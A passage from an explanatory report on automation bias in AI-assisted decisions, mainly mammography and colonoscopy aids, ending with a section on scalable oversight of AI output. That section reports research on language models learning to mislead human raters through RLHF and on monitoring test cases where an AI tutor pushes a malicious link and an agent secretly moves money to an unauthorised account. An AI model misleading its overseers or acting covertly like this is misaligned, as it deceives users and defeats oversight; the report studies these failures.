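Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI system's suggestion, and could then revise their answer. Others had to click to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these forcing designs with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table gives the results for choosing the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
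|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who used them still did much worse than people without AI on meals the AI system got wrong. Their overall accuracy was also no higher than that of people shown immediate explanations. Since they did better than that group when the AI system was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the table implies that accuracy on the other meals was about 67% with the forcing designs and 72% with immediate explanations.

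The study pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences between them. It is often cited in support of deciding first, but it can't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Displaying the AI system's confidence as a percentage also made no significant difference.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs failed particularly among people low in "need for cognition", a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also concluded that people high in this trait benefited more, but their data support this only for the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement ingredient. When people only had to choose what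 to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait when they judged loan applications with AI help.

People also dislike being slowed down. In the meal experiment, when the AI system was wrong, participants tended to do better with the designs they trusted and liked less. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate being slowed down, but most other users to abandon systems that do this.

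In screening, if the software stores the compulsory first decision, the programme can also count how often readers drop a correct recall after seeing that the aid flagged nothing. The count leaves out anything they missed in a less careful first search.

### Explaining the output

Designers hope that explaining an aid's output will help people notice when its reasoning is bad. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with AI predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps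 showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from the ordinary models raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Predictions from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The roughly two-point difference between the biased conditions could easily have been due to chance. The heat maps sometimes highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but clinicians did not reliably take this as a warning.

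*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and ignore an explanation if using it to check takes as much work as solving the problem themselves. In five experiments with 731 people, most of whom were solving mazes with AI help, explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier than doing the task alone. A line drawn through a maze is easy to check because a wrong route runs into a wall, but a heat map on an X-ray is harder to check because the clinician still has to decide whether the highlighted area is abnormal.

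*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested withholding part of the explanation to make people think. In the experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. People relied less on wrong suggestions when given partial explanations than when given none, and least when given full explanations. This fits the account based on effort, because a full explanation makes the answers in both tasks easy to verify.

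None of these explanations would help much with a problem the aid didn't flag. An aid can explain a mark by showing what it detected, but it can't do this for a problem it missed. Showing which areas the software analysed, or which kinds of problem it can't detect, could help readers see where the absence of a mark means little. The experiments above did not test this kind of explanation, which covers the aid's scope rather than a particular answer.

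### Making people accountable

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with their simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias*. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Nothing Skitka tried in the earlier experiment had significantly reduced omission errors, so this is one of the more promising results for cases where an aid gives no alert.

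The effect may be smaller in medicine, where professionals already answer for their mistakes. Accountability also works only if someone discovers the error. A missed cancer may not be discovered for years, although a programme can measure how often cancers are missed by adding known cases to the routine workload.

The programme also has to decide which errors readers are accountable for. If it investigates only missed cancers, readers can protect themselves by recalling more healthy women. Reviewing unnecessary recalls as well would avoid rewarding this.

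### Training

Training for CAD has often focused on false marks. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, gave eight qualified readers two months of training, including six practice sets of 75 to 100 cases. The share of cancers fell from 25% in the first sets to 5% in the last, so that readers would learn to dismiss marks when cancer was uncommon. This probably helps prevent unnecessary recalls, but it gives readers little practice at finding cancers the software has missed, because a set of 100 cases with five cancers may contain only one that the software missed, or none.

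A more general course in the limits of AI does not fully protect people from its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

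All the physicians in the trial were trained, so it doesn't show whether training helped. The gap between the groups might have been larger without training. There was also no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from correct advice raising one group's scores rather than wrong advice lowering the other's. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that physicians may benefit more from language models if they also have training in AI. That is compatible with the trial, since a course could teach people to use good advice better without teaching them to detect bad advice.

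A test of whether training reduces false reassurance would randomly assign some readers to practise on cases the aid had missed, with feedback after each one, and then measure how many of the aid's misses they caught in new cases. It would also have to count false alarms, because readers who have just seen many missed cancers may start recalling too many healthy patients.

### Where to set the alert threshold

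Most aids calculate a score for each case, or each place on an image, and flag it if the score is above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the aid misses fewer problems but flags more harmless cases. The example below uses invented figures for 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and assumes that dismissing the marks on a normal case takes 15 seconds.

| | High threshold | Medium threshold | Low threshold |
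|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked | 48 | 54 | 57 |
| Cancers left unmarked | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Normal cases marked | 994 | 2,982 | 4,970 |
| Extra reading time | 4 hours | 12 hours | 21 hours |
| Risk of cancer if unmarked | 1 in 750 | 1 in 1,160 | 1 in 1,660 |

Suppose readers find 85% of marked cancers and 40% of unmarked ones. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one raises the number they find from 45.6 to 48.3 but adds about 2,000 false marks. If readers then take marks less seriously, and their detection of marked cancers falls from 85% to 80%, the gain disappears. They may also find the absence of marks more reassuring.

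Gilbert and colleagues studied software with a low threshold, set to detect about 85% of masses and 98% of calcium deposits, with 2.5 false marks per woman. It marked 64% of the normal cases. Readers recalled 7% of the marked normal cases and 2% of the unmarked ones. The marks may not have caused all of that difference, because the same harmless features can both trigger a mark and look suspicious to a reader.

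The software also drew larger marks where its suspicion score was higher. Readers recalled 94% of the cancers with a large mark for a mass and 71% of those with a small one. For normal cases, the figures were 10% and 5%. Graded marks therefore let a programme use a low threshold without presenting weak and strong findings as equally serious, though they don't help readers find a cancer that scores too low to be marked.

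Readers recalled 29 of the 193 cancers that had no mark in the right place. This shows only that readers did not always follow the software. Gilbert and colleagues thought it demonstrated that missing marks had not misled the readers, but they did not report how many of the 193 the same readers would have recalled without the software. Nearly all of these cancers were diagnosed after the original screening, and many may not have been visible then.

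An aid could also have a third output for unclear cases. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that medical software should decline to classify these cases and refer them to an expert, so that its uncertain guesses don't look like confident ones. But Gitau also points out that neural networks tend to be overconfident. If the software confidently gives a cancer a low score, it won't refer the case, and readers may trust that score more because they know the software refers doubtful cases.

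### Dividing cases instead of combining judgements

All these safeguards assume that a person should see the aid's output and then decide. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) questioned that assumption in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, professional radiologists estimated the probability of medical conditions from chest X-rays, either alone or with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

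The AI system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Confident predictions improved accuracy, and uncertain ones reduced it. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. If a faint shadow raised both the radiologist's estimate of disease and the AI system's, the radiologist therefore counted it almost twice.

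Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to the AI system or to a radiologist working without AI. Cases with a confident prediction would go to the AI system, and radiologists would read the rest.

This division removes one source of false reassurance, because a person who never sees the aid's output can't defer to it on a particular case. It should also reduce the low-prevalence effect, because cancer is more common in the examinations that people still read. In the Spanish trial, those examinations contained at least 16 cancers per 1,000, compared with about 6 before sorting.

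However, when the cases are divided this way, nobody catches the aid's confident errors. Whether this helps overall depends on how many of those errors readers would have corrected.

The radiology experiment gives another reason to keep people involved. Clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, but the AI system did not use it, so nobody considers the history if a case goes to the software alone. This matters more in a hospital than in screening, where most women have no symptoms and the history is often brief.

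The calculation also depends on how people currently behave. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis suggests that a result from a task where the AI system was stronger may not apply to tasks where people are stronger. The radiologists were reading past cases for an experiment, and they might have learned when to trust the predictions if they had received months of feedback. A programme could compare the two arrangements directly by randomly assigning cases either to be divided between radiologists and the AI system or to be assessed by both, but it would have to count the cancers missed in cases that no radiologist read.

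### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

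These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the duties moved to 2 August 2028. Those products included most diagnostic software when the Act passed in 2024.

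A company could meet the wording on awareness with a paragraph in the manual. The Warwick experiments suggest that this would achieve little, since a mild warning changed nothing and a strong one did not help people find unmarked cancers. Gitau recommends changing the software, for example by requiring users to explicitly confirm a recommendation and by making it easy to disagree. The experiment by Beck and colleagues supports making disagreement easy, because people rejected fewer AI answers when rejecting one took extra typing. A confirmation button has less support, and users could start clicking it out of habit.

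Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such rules create "a false sense of security", because agencies adopt a flawed algorithm believing that a person will catch its errors. The rules also let agencies and suppliers blame that person when something goes wrong. False reassurance can therefore affect regulators and hospital managers who count on a reader to catch the tool's errors, as well as readers who see no marks.

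Green's evidence comes largely from uses such as courts and public services, and oversight sometimes helps, as when PRAIM's readers found some cancers in cases tagged "normal". But his proposed remedy suits screening well. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that its planned form of oversight works before adopting it. For a mammography aid, that evidence would have to include how often readers using the aid catch the cancers it misses. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not specify that test or a minimum result.

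## Checking for lost skill and missed cases after adoption

Even if a hospital gathers the evidence that Green asks for before adopting an aid, that evidence could be out of date a year later. Readers may trust the aid more after months of use. They may also lose some of their unaided skill, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. The supplier may update the software, the hospital may buy a new scanner, or the mix of patients may change.

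Fairly small changes can matter. In the earlier break-even example, an aid with 90% sensitivity helped readers slightly, but an update that cut its sensitivity to 85% would make it do slightly more harm than good.

Lost skill is harder to notice because it makes the aid look better. Suppose readers caught 80% of cancers before adoption. A year later, they catch 79% with the aid and 75% on days without it. Comparing the two current figures suggests that the aid adds four points, although the programme now finds a smaller share of cancers than before. Nobody could detect that decline without the figure from before adoption. A study of colonoscopy in Poland found a similar pattern.

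### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after working with an aid. Four Polish centres installed polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done on AI-free days in the three months after it. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation to give doctors time to get used to the software.

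The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With an adenoma or cancer | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

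In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work alone.

In the months after installation, doctors found adenomas more often with the software than without it. They found them less often with the software than they had before it was installed, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of colonoscopy software may have exaggerated its benefit, because using the software might have made doctors worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard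 to support without checking whether the doctors doing the unaided colonoscopies in each trial had also used the software.

### Was it lost skill?

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that busier, more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. Zhou adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. If doctors rushed because of the extra patients, withdrawal times might have shown it.

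The mix of patients also changed. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen. But the later group was slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and patients aged 60 or over had more than three times the odds of an adenoma. The researchers adjusted only for whether patients were under 60, so age differences within those two categories may have affected the result. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation, since the study compared autumn with winter.

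*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that the other measures of detection did not fall significantly, but this is weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about the same proportional fall as in the detection rate, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the confidence interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction.

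The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for much of the fall. Their adenoma detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them examined by the women. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may affect female endoscopists more. But unusually high results tend to fall back towards the average anyway, as the researchers acknowledge when they discuss the centres with the highest starting rates.

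Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) shows how quickly unaided performance can drop. People who had AI help with arithmetic or reading for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Reduced effort seems a likelier explanation than lost skill, since they are unlikely to have forgotten how to do arithmetic in 15 minutes. The difference matters to a hospital because doctors might drop a habit after a few weeks without AI, while lost skill would need retraining.

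Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, describe a third possibility, which they call skill reallocation. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors may get less practice at spotting them and focus more on other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

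Budzyń and his co-authors have become more cautious. The Hospitalist quoted them saying that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", but in their published reply to van de Sande and other critics, they called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is genuine. That description is fair, because AI, workload and a change of patients could all explain the result.

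### Studies that found no loss

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Two other colonoscopy studies are more reassuring, though both have weaknesses.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese hospital that had installed detection software in half its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years, half from each kind of room. They tracked doctors' results with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when a doctor finds adenomas more often than expected and falls when less often. Detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived improved even in the rooms without it, and the others showed no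 significant change.

Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that it covered only one hospital and no beginners, and that some of the researchers had developed the software. (The editorial also states that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but the Polish study included only experienced ones.)

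A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a more troubling result in the Japanese data. Doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without the software, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. However, distraction seems unlikely to make doctors overlook half of all invasive cancers, so the patients in the two kinds of room may have differed despite the matching. That would weaken any comparison between the rooms, but it matters less for the trend within the rooms without the software.

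Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 doctors in Norway before the doctors had the AI software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
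|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. If they paid it little attention, using it was unlikely to weaken their skills. The less experienced doctors had up to two years of extra practice by the last phase, and three of them performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in that phase.

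*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent, but the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If doctors search less carefully only while they are used to having help, detection would fall on the Polish AI-free days and recover in the last Norwegian phase. In that case, the Polish design is the better guide to the effects of a one-day software failure, and the Norwegian design is more useful for a hospital that stops using the software altogether.

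### Following up interval cancers

A breast-screening programme can link its records to a cancer registry and calculate its sensitivity each year, counting interval cancers as misses. The difficulty is that cancers are rare. To compare two periods, the number of cancers needed in each is approximately:

cancers per period = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, and the factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the formula gives about 1,090 cancers per period. At six cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 180,000 screening examinations before adoption and another 180,000 after it. A programme that screens 60,000 women a year would need three years of screening after adoption and then have to wait for the last interval cancers to appear.

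False reassurance will often cause a smaller fall than this. If the aid misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 30 percentage points, overall sensitivity falls by only 3 points. Detecting a fall of that size would take about 490,000 examinations in each period.

The follow-up is more informative if the programme stores the aid's original output and software version with every examination. It can then check whether interval cancers are increasing among women whose mammograms the aid left unmarked. If they increase after an update, the programme can run the old version on the same mammograms to see whether it would have marked them.

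### Rereading cases the aid called normal

A programme can get earlier warning by asking other readers to examine a sample of the cases that the aid rated normal. These readers should not know the rating, and the sample should be mixed with suspicious cases. Otherwise the readers will expect to find nothing and may miss the same cancers that the aid missed.

This method can detect a breakdown in the software, but not a gradual decline. In the control group of the German PRAIM study, readers found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations that the software had rated normal. At that rate, a review of 2,000 such cases would find either no cancer or one. If a new mammography machine made the software rate half of all cancers as normal, the 2,000 cases would contain about ten cancers, assuming that six women in 1,000 have cancer and the software rates 57% of examinations as normal. Reviewing 2,000 cases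 at half a minute each would take about 17 hours.

Reviewers could find more cancers for the same effort by concentrating on cases that scored just below the alert threshold. But they would overlook cancers to which the software gave very low risk scores, so some of the sample should still be random. Reviewers will also miss some cancers that are hard for anyone to see.

In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, Paola Clauser recommends routine local audits of AI, especially after software or equipment updates, according to Diagnostic Imaging. A quick first check would be to run the updated software on a fixed set of past cancers and normal cases, though this tests only the software and not how readers respond to it.

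### Turning the aid off

Withholding the aid from some cases is the most direct way to find out what readers can do without it. Comparing their current unaided results with their pre-adoption results can reveal lost skill, and comparing their current aided and unaided results shows what the aid contributes now. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

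Colonoscopy suits this method because adenomas are common. Detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22% takes about 810 colonoscopies in each period, which a few busy centres can do in months. The method is harder to use in breast screening because of the shortage of cancers described above.

The programme can turn the aid off for whole days, as in Poland, or for randomly chosen cases. Random cases allow a fairer comparison because staffing and patients vary from day to day. But the screen must make clear that the aid is off. If it simply showed no marks, readers could be falsely reassured that the aid had examined the image and found nothing. Readers may search harder when they see the notice, so the results may reflect their best unaided performance.

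Withholding a useful aid could also harm patients. Programmes with double reading could reduce that risk by hiding the output from only one reader. Many pairs of readers in PRAIM already worked this way.

Some doctors propose working without AI to maintain skill as well as test it. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest regular periods of routine work or simulation with the software turned off. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend AI-free sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the software's boxes instead of polyps. Neither letter cites a trial showing that such practice preserves skill or how much of it people would need.

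### Planting known cases

Real threats are so rare in airport screening that screeners almost never get feedback on how well they detect them. Threat image projection software provides that feedback by inserting the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the threat was fictitious. Managers can also see how often each screener catches the planted threats.

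Evans and colleagues similarly added known cancers to a hospital's ordinary screening workload. Radiologists missed far more of them there than in a separate test session, which suggests that planting occasional known cases does not by itself make readers as alert as they are in a test. The researchers did not test whether feedback on planted cases helps readers catch more real cancers.

Separate tests are easier to organise. AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases* describes PERFORMS, a set of 60 examinations that every reader in the British breast-screening programme must assess. Each reader gets individual feedback and a comparison with the others. Such a test can identify a reader who has fallen behind, but it will probably overstate how many cancers readers catch in daily work.

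Planting cancer cases can greatly reduce the time needed for monitoring. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 75% still takes about 1,090 readings of cancers per period, but the programme can get them without screening 180,000 women. If 44 readers each judged 25 planted cancers a year, they would provide 1,100 readings.

The saving is greater if the programme plants cancers that the aid has missed, because those are the cases that false reassurance should affect. The table assumes that the aid misses 10% of cancers and that overall sensitivity starts at 80%.

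| Readers' detection of cancers the aid misses | Planted readings per period | Fall in overall sensitivity | Ordinary examinations per period to detect that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 70% to 60% | 350 | 1 point | 4.3 million |
| Falls from 70% to 50% | 90 | 2 points | 1.1 million |
| Falls from 70% to 40% | 40 | 3 points | 490,000 |

These figures are based on the assumption that every reading is independent. As in a reader study, 90 readings of the same three cancers would provide little evidence about other cancers, so the programme needs a varied collection. It also has to run each new version of the software on that collection, because an update may mark some of the cancers that the old version missed.

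Planted cases take up readers' time without directly helping any patient, and staff must make sure that nobody contacts a patient about one. Readers may also learn to recognise planted cases, for example because the images come from an older machine or the patient's earlier mammograms are missing. If readers search those cases more carefully than others, they will perform better on them than in their ordinary work.

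Planting cases also makes cancer seem more common. A reader who examines 5,000 mammograms a year would normally see about 30 cancers, so 25 planted ones would nearly double the total. Fewer planted cases are enough to distort the rate among mammograms the aid leaves unmarked. An aid that misses 10% of cancers would leave about three of those 30 unmarked, and two planted cases a year would raise that to five. A reader who gets feedback on the planted cases might conclude that the aid misses more cancers than it does. The reader could then search unmarked images more carefully, which may be welcome, but also recall more healthy women. A programme that plants cases should therefore tell readers how often the aid misses real cancers, and monitor recalls as well as how many planted cancers readers find.

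## People judging AI output with AI help

People who check an AI system's answers often get even less feedback than radiologists. They may have to judge a program, a summary of a long document or a video without ever learning whether they were right. They increasingly use another AI system to help.

### Why people need help

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check a small language model's answer to a question about a long story. The checkers could consult the story and had only two possible answers to consider, but they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Computing and electronics students had ten minutes to check each program and misjudged 31% of the programs.

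Giving reviewers more time does not solve the problem. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example of code and still caught fewer bugs than an AI system did. The amount of work to check is also growing. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

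Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check alone. Much of the research on it concerns training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss a fault, training can reward it, so their false reassurance may affect every later user of the model.

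Besides written critiques, which may omit the worst fault, researchers have tested three other kinds of aid:

- In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Neither model may mention the weak point.
- A model can propose answers and give reasons for them. The right answer may not be among them.
- A model can break a question into subtasks, answer those it is confident about, and leave the rest to a person. The subtasks may omit what the question was about.

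### Sending people the questions a model finds hard

One plan for oversight is to keep the model's answer when it is confident and ask a person when it is not. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this plan with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. ("Complementarity" means that people and AI together do better than either alone.)

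The 1,886 items came from nine sources. Some items required expert knowledge or reasoning, some asked for facts a person could look up, and others were about a long story. In three of the sets, participants read a record of an AI assistant's behaviour and decided whether it was suspicious.

The 420 people who answered without GPT-5-mini's help were online fact-checkers, not experts in the subjects. They were not strictly unaided, because they could search the web and consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

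Xu and colleagues dropped one set because the model got nearly all of it right. On the 952 test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best way of dividing the items between the model and the participants reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that from no gain.

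People could add little to the model's accuracy, because they were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even a perfect division of items between people and the model would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which items people should handle. A low score meant the model was likely to be wrong, but people tended to find those items hard too.

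The researchers then tested two kinds of help on 191 items where the model was least confident. One group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and another group of 59 worked on subtasks. The table covers 122 of these items because the researchers used the others to set up the scheme. The model counts as wrong on an item if its most common answer over 20 attempts was wrong, so one of the two displayed answers could still be right.

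| Correct answers | No help from the model | Two answers shown | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All 122 items | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 29.0). When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance (−2.2 to 12.7).

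This is a poor result for a scheme that sends people precisely these items. If people had decided all 122 without the model's help, they would have lost about 26 of its 46 correct answers and corrected about 15 of its 76 errors. With the two answers in view, they would have lost about 18 and corrected about 19. The help raised people's accuracy from clearly below the model's to about equal, so the programme could have done almost as well by keeping the model's answers and paying nobody. About eight of the 12 correct answers gained through the help were on items that the model already had right.

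### Was it over-reliance?

When the model was wrong, participants in a study by Xu and colleagues still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Those who did were right in 22% of cases, compared with 29% for those who rejected it.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 17.4 and 5.3 about one time in twelve. Following the model was also reasonable, since it was right on 38% of these items, compared with 28% for people without its help. Unlike the experienced readers in the eye-tracking study, these participants had little accuracy to lose by following the model when it was wrong, because people without its help got only 19% of those items right.

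On 15 of the 191 items, most people answered correctly without help, but most of those who saw two wrong answers did not. Eight of these items were factual questions that people could look up, which suggests that some participants stopped searching once they had a plausible answer. Others were tedious logic puzzles or questions about jokes. Different people answered in each condition, so chance may account for some of these reversals.

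Suggestions helped most when they were easy to check, for example when participants learned from an answer what to look for in a long story. Participants also tended to favour the first answer even when the second was correct.

### When the subtasks leave out the question

Splitting items into subtasks produced more extreme false reassurance. GPT-5-mini divided each item into about nine subtasks, answered those it was confident about, passed about a fifth to people, and combined all the answers into one. The final answer was wrong on all 17 items about suspicious behaviour.

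In one of the conversations, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments, answered them all confidently and sent none to a person. Guessing yes or no would have been right about half the time, so the final answers probably did not address the question.

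The method did better on questions that needed several separate facts, each of which people could look up. On the long stories, it raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model alone also scored 62.5%. People had handled only about one in 200 of the subtasks, so this was hardly a success for human oversight.

Xu and colleagues suggest that subtasks carry less risk of over-reliance because participants did not see the model's answers. But elsewhere they describe an interface that displayed those answers.

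No confidence threshold could pick out the model's errors on the suspicious-behaviour items, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Yet people had the most to add on these items. In the tutoring conversations, they caught assistants coaxing the user to find someone's email address, while the model caught suspicious links. Dividing cases by the kind of threat might work better than dividing them by confidence, but that idea comes from a few dozen conversations and needs its own test.

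### Critiques of code

McAleese's team at OpenAI got more encouraging results in an earlier test of code review. The team trained a model called CriticGPT to critique ChatGPT's code. To know where the bugs were, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones and check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. When contractors compared critiques of ChatGPT's own mistakes without knowing who had written each critique, they preferred the model's to a person's in 63% of cases. But the models also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did.

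In another condition, contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. The edited critiques were more complete than those by contractors working alone. They included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than those people wrote without help.

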